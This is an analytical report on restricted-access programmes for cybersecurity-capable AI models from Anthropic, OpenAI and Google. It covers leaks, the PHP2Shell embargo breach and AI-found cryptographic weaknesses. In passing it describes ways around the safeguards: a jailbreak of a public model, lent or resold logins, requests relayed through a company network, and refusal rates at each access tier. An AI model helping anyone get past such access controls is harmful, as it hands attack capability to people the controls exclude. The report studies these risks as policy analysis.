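Gizmodo suggested a simpler explanation, that the reported Chinese access may have been just SK Telecom's place in Glasswing, retold by people who knew only part of the story. Semafor had written that it did not know which organisation had accessed the model or how, and two days later the *Post* described a Korean partner that officials thought was too close to China. The explanation does not fit perfectly, because using a jailbreak on the public Fable 5 is different from being an approved user of Mythos.

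Anthropic's reply is consistent with either version. The White House could have complained about a Korean company's ties to China without claiming that anyone in China had used the model, and a ban on use from China doesn't prove that nobody broke it. Still, a suspicion with no named source or group and no published evidence is too weak to count as a leak.

### The programme from July to December

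After June, Anthropic widened access to Mythos in two ways. It gave more people the model's results without access to the model itself, and it admitted more organisations to direct use. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security. Customers receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but cannot ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic argued that the main danger comes from direct access, where a malicious user can steer the model. A stolen Claude Security login would be much less useful to an attacker than a partner's login, though it could still reveal the flaws in the victim's own code.

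On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. The lowest covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and the second adds authorised attacks on a client's systems. The third, which Glasswing's members joined, has the fewest restrictions and is for organisations that test safety-critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member of this tier, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. This should prevent another dispute over names that the government had not seen, and it also lets the US government influence which foreign companies can use the model to defend themselves.

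Two Indian organisations reported access in November. The national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, was running small experiments, according to The Indian Express's *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. The agency held back larger and more sensitive data because the model runs on other people's servers, which is a drawback of hosted access for partners.

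The other was Data Ingenious, an email and software company in Jaipur with more than 3,500 employees. It gained access to Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released on 9 November, and its chief executive wrote that Mythos 5.2 security was "now delivered to our customers". The company's own statement described only plans to check its products for flaws. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) noted that the statement did not give the company's tier or specify who there could use the model. Outsiders cannot tell whether customers were getting safer software or something closer to access to the model.

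On 1 December unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that verified American public-sector security teams could now use Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's cloud for government work. It also described a project by the consultancy Booz Allen in which a single analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight live systems in 12 days, a job that had previously taken a larger team several months. Such a project needs fewer people with access, but each of them learns about far more flaws.

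Anthropic did not update the June total of 200 organisations in its August or October announcements. A new total would be less informative than the June one, because the programme now mixes individual researchers, whole companies and agencies, and customers who see only results.

### How long the restriction has to last

Every expansion makes confidentiality harder to keep. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the company Exabeam, told SC Media that more partners meant more problems with controlling access and "a larger blast radius if controls fail". Anthropic accepted this risk because it thought restricting access would be useful only for a short time. On 2 June, it forecast that many rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. It expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers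 to need the best available security tools by then.

On this argument, access has to stay restricted only until rivals catch up. Until then, keeping the model from attackers gives defenders time to fix their software. Afterwards, attackers can get similar abilities elsewhere, and the restriction mainly hurts defenders who still lack access. It therefore makes sense to begin with few partners, whose mistakes are easier to prevent, and to admit many more as rivals get closer. The argument also suggests judging a leak by how many attackers gain access and for how long. If one criminal group steals a login, defenders lose their head start against that group, perhaps only until Anthropic cancels the login, whereas if a rival releases a comparable model to everyone without safeguards, defenders permanently lose their head start against all attackers.

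The forecast covers December 2026 to June 2027, which looks too late for OpenAI. When Anthropic made the forecast, OpenAI was already testing GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised security model, with selected users. In mid-June an American official said that no other model on the market exceeded Mythos's level, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. DW reported that within about two weeks the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Officials evidently thought it was at or near Mythos's level.

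The prediction was about "many" other companies, but OpenAI is only one, and it restricted its model instead of releasing it without safeguards. Anthropic's tests on Amazon's findings provide little evidence about the rest of the field. Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 in them, but Haiku 4.5 did too, so the task was too easy to show whether a model belonged in Mythos's class. The prediction could still come true by June 2027.

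Secrecy will still be necessary after rivals match Mythos Preview, because Anthropic keeps restricting newer models. It had released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 by November, seven months after the Preview. It did not give 5.1 to ENISA or to the British government's AI institute, which had been among the first organisations outside the United States to test the Preview. Each model may need protection for only a few months, but the programme as a whole will need it for as long as Anthropic stays ahead of its competitors.

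The head start also helps only if defenders fix the flaws they find. By October, the programme's members and Anthropic had reported about 135,000 verified flaws since April, more than 33,000 of them of high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* put the number of patches released so far at just over 9,300. The comparison is rough, since one patch can fix several flaws and only 33 organisations supplied the partners' figures. But it suggests that most of the flaws were still open after half of the minimum period Anthropic had forecast. Once other companies' models can find the same flaws, attackers will be able to learn about them without a leak.

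## Keeping the flaws that AI finds secret until they are fixed

An attacker who wants the flaws that Mythos can find may either gain access to the model or obtain what somebody else has already found with it. The findings are easier to use, because an attacker with a stolen login still has to choose a target, run the model and check its answers before Anthropic notices. A list of unfixed flaws lets the attacker skip the search, and it stays useful until fixes reach users.

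Such flaws have become cheap to find but are no less dangerous. In July 2026 the security company Searchlight Cyber used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, to find a flaw in WordPress that let attackers run their own code on a website without logging in. The search took about ten hours and $25 of computing, and exploit brokers would pay vastly more for such a flaw. Demonstration attacks were circulating within hours of the fix, and real attacks followed in under two days. Attackers often work out a flaw by studying its fix. A leaked confidential report explaining how to reproduce the flaw would save them that work and reach them before anyone had a fix to install.

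### Glasswing's backlog

By 22 May, most of Glasswing's partners had each found hundreds of flaws of high or critical severity, for a total of more than 10,000. Anthropic did not say how many of these the partners had fixed, but it did give figures for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. It had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75, leaving 86% open. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them, so about 94% of the serious flaws it had reported or confirmed were unfixed.

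The share was so high partly because many of the reports were recent. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and Anthropic may have missed fixes that maintainers didn't announce. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

Slower reporting means fewer people know about a flaw, at first mainly Anthropic's staff and the six outside firms that check its findings. But it also leaves the software open to attack for longer. Anthropic follows the industry's usual timetable, under which the finder publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner. The deadline puts pressure on maintainers, but a volunteer with dozens of new reports may miss it.

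### The agreements that partners signed

Anthropic also controlled what its partners could tell each other and outsiders. *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) includes a letter from the congressman to Dario Amodei. He wrote that partners had signed a non-disclosure agreement that barred them from sharing the critical flaws they found through Glasswing with other organisations. He asked Anthropic to drop that restriction, giving the example of a large hospital that finds a flaw with Mythos and cannot warn smaller hospitals running similar software.

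Anthropic soon gave way, and on 18 May Gottheimer's office announced that the company had made exceptions for urgent threats, which partners could now share with "trusted partners and relevant stakeholders". American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* explained that this allowed them to pass findings to community and regional banks outside the programme. JPMorgan was the only bank among the partners Anthropic had named at launch. Anthropic also faced pressure from competitors and regulators. Tech Brew's *anthropic loosens the lid on mythos* noted that OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI were offering rival models to large organisations, and that regulators were uneasy about the secrecy.

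The original rule had a reasonable justification. Each warning means more people could leak the flaw, and a small hospital usually has to wait for the supplier to repair its software, which may take weeks. If the hospital's IT contractor mentions the problem to a friend in the meantime, every other user of the software is at greater risk.

But a hospital that cannot repair a system can still disconnect it from the internet, restrict who can reach it or watch it for signs of a break-in. It may also need the warning because attackers could find the flaw on their own, and secrecy would then keep only the defenders from knowing about it. Gottheimer accepted that partners should vet the organisations they warn. His objection is persuasive where the recipient can protect itself before a fix arrives, but less so where it can only wait. Often the recipient doesn't need to know how the attack works.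 A warning to keep a particular device off the internet until Thursday is enough, although an attacker who saw it would learn which device to examine.

Gottheimer asked OpenAI to give the organisations in its own security programme the same freedom. OpenAI had already reserved a similar freedom for itself in its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025). The company promised to report flaws privately and normally to wait for the supplier's consent before publishing, but it could tell others without that consent in some circumstances.

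### Ten weeks of secrecy about PHP

The best-documented failure to keep AI-found flaws secret happened outside Glasswing, in October 2026. It involved PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. In 2024 a developer fixing problems found by an outside audit noticed that PHP could misbehave when it ran out of memory. At that point PHP stops what it is doing and jumps to its clean-up routine, which may treat half-built data as complete. An attacker who can influence that data may be able to make the server run commands.

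Nobody had demonstrated such an attack in 2024, and every proposed repair had drawbacks, such as breaking older programs. The maintainers discussed the problem for two years. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that the team had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

The security firm Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's models on 30 July 2026, at the request of the PHP Foundation, which supports the language. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a working attack based on the 2024 problem, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*. OpenAI reported the same cause that day. Another security firm, Wiz, reported a further attack route on 24 August. The PHP team also used Claude Mythos and an OpenAI tool, Daybreak Red, to check reports and test attacks, so the repair involved models with restricted access.

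Everyone involved worked under an embargo, an agreement to keep the flaw secret until 22 October. The group was already large. It included the PHP team, Calif, Wiz and OpenAI. The PHP team's *News Archive* (2026) confirms that Linux distributors and companies supporting old PHP versions also received the patches in advance. OpenAI and its partners had briefed the White House, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and foreign governments. TechRadar's *Website admins across the world bracing for impact* (2026) reported that the security firm watchTowr and Florian Roth, a researcher at Nextron Systems, also knew.

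The embargo held publicly for 70 of its planned 72 days, counting from Calif's report.

### How word escaped

On 20 October a self-employed consultant using the name petecooper posted on the forum Hacker News that PHP was about to announce two serious flaws. The post gave the flaws' catalogue numbers but a wrong severity score. In an apology quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, petecooper took full responsibility and denied any connection with the organisations involved. A contact had told petecooper that there was no embargo, and the contact's source had told her the same.

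The warning had therefore passed through at least two people before it reached petecooper, and the condition attached to it had been lost. A signed agreement like Glasswing's would not have bound petecooper either, since it binds only those who sign, but it might have made the first person in the chain more careful. PHP's embargo depended on goodwill. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* describes the labelling system that security teams use to mark who may see a piece of information, and stresses that it is voluntary and has no legal force.

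PHP2Shell is the nickname for the two flaws. The timeline below draws on the PHP Foundation's account and traffic data from Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, and on Amazon's observations as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit the flaws on an Amazon decoy server |
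| 20 October, about 15:00 | The catalogue numbers start circulating online |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces an urgent release and brings it forward to 21 October |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake, then deletes it |
| 20 October, about 23:00 | Defensive advice given to a few infrastructure companies may leak |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the first of several more attempts |
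| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The software supplier Chainguard publishes packages containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix to everyone |

The forum post contained no technical details, but people could tell from it where to look. Roth and watchTowr soon confirmed publicly that the flaws were real. iTnews' *Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken* (2026) reported that within hours another researcher had posted supposedly full details and two demonstration attacks, though iTnews could not confirm that the attacks worked.

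The attempt on 17 October is harder to explain, because it came three days before the first known leak. The attacker used a commercial anonymity service, and Amazon could not tell how they had learned of the flaws. Somebody inside the embargo may have talked, or the attacker may have found the flaws independently, as Wiz did within two weeks of Calif. If the attacker found them independently, more discretion from those inside the embargo would not have kept the flaws secret.

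Chainguard's early release caused the most bitter argument. The company had received the patch in advance so that it could be ready at the agreed hour, but it published more than six hours early. The PHP Foundation accused it of breaking the embargo unilaterally, which let attackers compare the new packages with the old ones and work out the flaw while most users still had no patch to install. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised but denied harming other defenders. 24 Chasa's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния език PHP*, citing Politico, reported that Lorenc believed attacks had already started and called the amount of evidence needed to justify breaking an embargo a grey area.

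Lorenc was right that attempts had begun, because both Amazon and Fastly recorded activity before 07:41. It is unclear whether any of them could have succeeded against a real site. The early packages protected only those who could switch to them immediately, and anyone could see from them what the fix changed. Releasing them early probably did more harm than good, unless attackers already had a working method.

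A company can also reveal a flaw without publishing a fix. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* criticised an unnamed vendor for switching on network-wide filters before the agreed date. Attackers can send test requests to such a filter, see which ones it blocks and infer what it is designed to stop. The argument is sound, although Fastly sells competing protection and so had a reason to complain.

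### What harm followed

The leak kept administrators up for a night and left many organisations without their websites for a while. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider taking offline anything they could not fix right away. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its guidance on the flaws.

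The internet company Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts to use the flaws in the ten hours before the release and hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and the total soon reached millions. Such counts exaggerate the danger because they include defensive checks. Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaws, and about a third were labelled as defensive checks, though an attacker can use the same label.

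Three weeks after the patch, ITPro knew of only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reported that the first successful attack on record hit decoy servers run by the researcher Adel Karimi. The security firm Dream then found that Chinese hackers had broken into 25 servers in a campaign that began on 23 October. According to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026), they combined PHP2Shell with a separate Linux flaw to take over firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks. In one network affiliated with the US government, they then attacked the system that manages employees' accounts. Palo Alto's own researchers withdrew an earlier claim that PHP2Shell was behind an attack on a European government body, according to Mynavi News' *PHP2Shellの緊急修正だけでは不十分、稼働環境の検証と侵害調査が必要* (2026).

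The true number may be higher. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* pointed out that one version of the attack reads passwords and keys from a server's memory without running any code there, so victims may never find a trace of it.

The leak probably did not cause the break-ins Dream found. They began the day after the original release date, and the WordPress case shows that attackers can be ready within two days of an ordinary release. But the leak clearly took a day of preparation away from defenders and caused a scramble. That did real harm, though much less than if the details had leaked in August, when PHP had no fix.

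Many users would have been exposed whatever happened in October. On 19 November, Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) cited an estimate by the internet-scanning company Censys that more than half of some 50 million exposed servers remained unpatched. The danger to their owners came from the release itself, which made the flaw public along with a fix they didn't install.

### Who should hear first

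OpenAI responded by proposing a procedure for the next flaw of this size. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) sets out its five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and build a fix, then use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare, such as software distributors and hosting companies, hear early.
3. Governments join.
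4. Once the plans are settled, maintainers tell a wider circle of distributors and operators.
5. After the release, those involved publish guidance and help users install the fix.

Maintainers decide which organisations to tell early based on how many others each one protects, how long it needs to act and whether it can handle sensitive information. They give each one only what its job requires. A company that writes filters may need a working attack to test them, while a website operator may need only a date. Microsoft has shared flaws early with chosen security companies since 2008.

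These rules address Gottheimer's objection better than a general permission to share would. They would let a large hospital warn a small one, but would also require someone to decide what the small one needs to know. They would not have stopped the chain of hearsay that ended with petecooper. OpenAI has asked maintainers and researchers how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of a leak. It also expects far more such findings in the coming months, and people who receive an urgent secret every week may become careless about keeping it.

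### Weaknesses in cryptography, December 2026

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A quick software update cannot fix these weaknesses. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not disclose which algorithms are affected, how they found the weaknesses or exactly when. Both companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public.

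Anthropic had been much more open about earlier work. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other was on a deliberately weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them endangered nobody. The December findings, by contrast, concern cryptography that people rely on every day.

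Outsiders could still learn a good deal. Three days before the companies spoke, the US National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reported that the agency cited recent progress in cryptographic and mathematical research. The companies said that the post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses. Those standards replace older public-key methods, such as RSA and elliptic curves, which computers use to agree on secret keys and sign messages. The weaknesses are therefore very probably in one or more of those older methods.

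Press reports gave further clues about the discovery. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that the agency had confirmed the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) said the Financial Times had reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a widely used form of RSA. These details give a capable mathematician fewer places to look and good reason to think there is something to find, although they do not reveal an attack.

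The companies were probably right to issue the warning anyway, because an organisation can move to the new standards without knowing which old algorithm is weak. The same reasoning supports the alerts governments issued about PHP the night before the patch. An administrator who knew only that a serious flaw existed could still call in staff, prepare for the update or take a site offline. A public warning is easier to defend the more people can do without the details.

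The cryptographic secret has to be kept much longer than the PHP one. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years ahead of their earlier schedule, and many organisations with older equipment will presumably take longer. The companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop others from using their models to develop such attacks.

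None of these measures prevents another laboratory from making the same discovery. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. They appear to be continuing, arguing that a pause would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. This argument serves the companies' interests, but their own experience supports it. The two rivals found weaknesses separately within months, so a third laboratory could do so before most of the internet has switched, even if nobody at either company leaks anything.

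## OpenAI and Google: verified users and approved shortlists

Anthropic began Glasswing by choosing organisations, whereas OpenAI's security programme, which opened two months earlier, let people apply as individuals. In June 2026 OpenAI also tried a shortlist of companies that the US government had approved, and in October Google gave its best model to chosen security specialists first. A developer that admits companies mostly relies on them to know who is supposed to hold each login, which it would know itself if it admitted individuals.

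### Getting into OpenAI's programme

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the Trusted Access programme on 5 February, alongside the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's models refuse many requests that could help an attacker, which also hinders professional security testers. Trusted Access gives verified users fewer refusals, mostly on models that anyone can use. Someone who steals one of these accounts therefore usually gets a publicly available model with weaker safeguards. The exceptions are OpenAI's specialised security models, which the public cannot use.

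Individual applicants submit a photo of a government-issued ID, which the identity-checking company Persona processes, as Willison (2026) noted when the programme expanded in April. By the autumn, applicants also needed a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device holding a login secret that cannot be copied. OpenAI first set the key deadline at 1 September, then gave existing users until 1 October. Applicants must be at least 18, and the programme is not open in every region.

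A company's administrator applies on behalf of its staff, describes the security work and names the account they will use. As part of the application, OpenAI checks a government ID and basic company details. Once OpenAI approves the company, its administrators choose which employees or software projects get access. Under the May rules, a company could confirm that its own login system resisted phishing (tricking users into giving up their login details) instead of adopting OpenAI's account protections.

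OpenAI's programme began in February with automated checks for individuals and a limited set of organisations. On 14 April, a week after Glasswing's launch, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would expand to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's announcements in May and August gave no new totals, so the programme's later growth is unclear.

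In the April post, OpenAI also argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred to set objective criteria and automate the checks. Anthropic's Glasswing was an obvious example of the approach OpenAI was rejecting, though the post did not mention Anthropic.

### The tiers and the security models

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) showed how the models' responses changed with the user's level of access. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a demonstration attack for a published flaw. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote one but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to attack the live target and tested it on a practice server.

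OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two Daybreak access tiers in August. Daybreak Blue removed the separate systems that screen security requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model itself could still refuse. Daybreak Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to perform better at some kinds of attack.

OpenAI compared them on requests for advanced attack work, such as getting around a login check. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. On these figures, a stolen Red account would provide nearly all of the most dangerous kinds of assistance. A stolen Blue account would barely help with those, though it would still be useful for simpler work, including finding flaws.

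| Security model | First announced or documented | Access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | April 2026 | Vetted security companies, organisations and researchers |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | May 2026 | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure at first; by late November, only customers who already had it |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | August 2026 | Daybreak Red |
| GPT-6 Cyber | By late November 2026 | Daybreak Red organisations with a separate approval for this model |

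GPT-5.4-Cyber could analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI said GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, and did not expect it to be much more capable. GPT-5.6-Cyber was a bigger advance, and OpenAI used it to find more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system, all of which could help an attacker gain more control of a computer.

OpenAI tightened access as its models improved. Days before the August expansion, it had delayed its next model, Astra, because safety tests found critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Approved individuals could still have Red access then, but by late November OpenAI accepted Red applications only from organisations, although some individuals kept access as exceptions. Its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, kept their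 standard safeguards under Blue. An independent researcher with a verified identity could therefore still lack tools available to a researcher at a large company.

This is in tension with what OpenAI said in April. Its case for verifying individuals is strongest when a bad decision does limited harm, and a bad decision does more harm as models become more capable. OpenAI says it is working to bring Astra's reduced refusals to Blue users, so it may widen access again once it trusts its other safeguards.

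### Twenty companies get GPT-5.6 first

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, a much smaller group than Glasswing's. Quartz (2026) reported that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had requested the limited release so they could test the model's security before a wider one. Some partners could access the model through Amazon's cloud.

Accounts differ on who chose the companies. In a memo to staff, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the government was approving access customer by customer. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that OpenAI said it shared names and the government gave feedback. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. These accounts are compatible if OpenAI proposed the names and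 officials could object to them.

A White House official later denied that any approval was necessary. The official told Axios that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies", and pointed to an executive order of 2 June that bars mandatory licensing. That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen the government use export controls to force Anthropic's models off the market, so it had good reason not to treat a request as optional.

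OpenAI complied but publicly objected to making such a process the long-term default, arguing that it kept good tools from defenders and other users. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the broader arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. This informality also makes it harder to assign responsibility for a leak. If one of the 20 companies had shared its access with outsiders, OpenAI could have said that officials had cleared the company, and officials could have said that OpenAI had proposed it.

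*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* noted that OpenAI did not disclose the companies' names or what kinds of organisations they were. This gave attackers no list of targets, but also kept outsiders from judging whether the choices were sensible.

The restriction lasted 13 days. OpenAI planned to add more companies in the second week. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

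A stolen login to the GPT-5.6 Sol preview might have been dangerous, because OpenAI rated the model as competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of attack skills and was using the preview partly to find out whether its safeguards worked. But the thief would have had at most 13 days before the public release on 9 July, when the login would have lost most of its value. A stolen login to GPT-5.6-Cyber would have stayed valuable after that date.

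### Google's two weeks with Gemini 4 Carbon

In July Google DeepMind (2026) offered Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small model trained to find and fix flaws, in a limited pilot open only to governments and trusted partners. In September Google launched the Fairwind Program (*Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*) with more than 650 partners, over three times as many organisations as Glasswing had in June.

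Fairwind admits only organisations. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* calls for background checks, limits use to an organisation's own security team and requires organisations to track employees' use. Partners may not share or resell access. Fairwind has many partners, so it resembles a larger Glasswing more than OpenAI's route for individuals.

When Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, it gave access first to a smaller group of security specialists and planned to extend it to Fairwind partners as it assessed the safeguards, according to Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon*. Carbon had scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Google ran the test without the model's usual protections, so the score shows what someone might get from a version without them.

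Google made Carbon widely available on 10 November. The Free Press Journal's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Carbon To AI Mode In Search* put the wider release at about two weeks after the first defenders got access. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* reported Google as saying that the first users had quickly found previously unknown flaws. Those findings could still leak after Google lifted the restriction on the model.

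Such a short period gives defenders little time to fix anything. The serious flaws in open-source software in Anthropic's May report took an average of two weeks to fix, so a flaw that Carbon found on its first day might still have been unfixed when the public got the model. Google's staged release was probably more useful for testing Carbon's safeguards than for giving defenders a lasting lead.

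### Admitting people and admitting organisations

A developer that approves individuals can count them exactly. When it approves an organisation, the organisation's administrators decide how many employees to add, within the developer's limits. Anthropic caps the number in its higher tiers, but OpenAI's help pages give no general limit for an organisation. The 20 companies that tested GPT-5.6 could easily have given access to more people than a programme for 500 verified individuals would.

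Counting users is even harder when an organisation sends requests with an API key, a string of characters that identifies a program or project to OpenAI. Several engineers may use the same program, and the key does not show which of them wrote a request. OpenAI can require the organisation to record who wrote each request, but it may have to ask for that record after something goes wrong.

Organisations are easier to hold to a contract than individuals. Under OpenAI's terms, a company is responsible for everything done under its approved logins and must report suspected misuse immediately. If a breach leads to a third-party claim, the company must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limit on liability. Few individuals could pay that. An employer can also compare an employee's requests with their assigned work, whereas OpenAI may not know whether a test of a bank's systems is a real job.

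Misuse is easier to trace when an account belongs to an individual. If someone uses an account in one person's name to attack a hospital, OpenAI knows whom to question first. A company with poor records may be unable to find the employee who lent out a login, even if it investigates honestly. Organisational admission therefore works best when the developer also requires a separate login for each person.

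Physical keys help against theft because a stolen password is not enough to get in. They do less to stop an owner who wants to share access, since the owner can lend the key, run requests for somebody else or hand over a logged-in computer. OpenAI also requires a second way to sign in, which can be an ordinary passkey (a login secret stored on a phone or in a password manager) and may be easier to share. The contractor's employee in the Mythos case was reportedly a willing member of the group, so an identity check would not have prevented the leak.

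Resale is tempting for both individual and company members. An individual could pass the identity check honestly and then sell answers through a private chat. A company's API key could serve many buyers at once, and the heavy use might look normal for a security firm. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses it has approved in advance, so someone who copied a key could not simply use it from home. An insider could still pass requests through the company's network.

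Security companies already do legitimate work for others with these models. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists partners including IBM, Accenture and Cloudflare, which may use Daybreak in services for their clients. The clients receive these services but don't get direct access to the models. This helps organisations that lack security experts, but OpenAI depends on its partners to distinguish a client's reasonable request from an attempt to use the model through the partner.

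The two routes can get mixed up in practice. In the OpenAI forum post *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member wrote that support staff had suggested moving to a personal account because a work address could not use the required login protection. If the report is accurate, a security measure led support staff to steer a professional away from an account the employer could supervise, though one post cannot show how common this was.

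Individual verification is a good way to reach independent researchers when a leaked account would add little to what attackers can already do. For a model like GPT-5.6-Cyber, approving an organisation and each of its users is safer, as long as the organisation checks what they do. OpenAI's late-2026 rules come close to this division. The drawback is that talented people without a suitable employer have to wait for access.

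### Misuse that outsiders would not see

OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks will not prevent all misuse and describes them as one protection among several.

The checks have also malfunctioned. OpenAI's help pages say that after a technical fault in verification, the company removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. OpenAI apologised but did not explain the fault or say how many accounts were affected. It may have approved some people who had not properly passed the checks, but the apology does not establish this, and OpenAI did not report any misuse of the accounts.

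A lack of public reports would be weak evidence that nobody had shared or sold access. OpenAI's terms require customers to report suspected misuse to OpenAI, not to the public. Ordinary security tests run from a borrowed account would look much like the owner's work. OpenAI warned in April that it may know less about the user and their purpose when requests come through another company's platform. In the GPT-5.6 preview, journalists had no public list of participating companies to question.

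The Mythos access became public because someone gave Bloomberg evidence and a demonstration. A person making money from a resold account would have a strong reason to stay quiet, and a company afraid of losing its access might too.

A lack of public reports should only slightly lower the estimated chance of a leak, unless most leaks come to light. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that at least one member has shared an account, and a 20% chance that such sharing would become public. Hearing nothing would lower the first figure only to about 44%.

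## Leaks from earlier early-access programmes: LLaMA, Mistral and Sora

Some people leak a model because they want others to use it, whereas people who resell logins have good reason to keep quiet. Such leaks happened at least three times before Mythos, each after the developer had given chosen outsiders early access. In March 2023 somebody published the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA. In January 2024 somebody did the same with a model from the French company Mistral AI, and in November 2024 a group of artists opened OpenAI's unreleased video model, Sora, to the public.

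| | LLaMA | Mistral's model | Sora |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What outsiders received | Weights | Weights | Hosted access |
| Who got in | Researchers Meta approved individually | Selected customers | Artists OpenAI invited |
| Number admitted | Not published | "A few" | About 300 |
| Known terms | Research only, no commercial use | Not published | Responsible use, confidentiality |
| Time to the leak | 6 or 7 days after the announcement | At most about 4 months after the main training | About 9 months after OpenAI unveiled the model |
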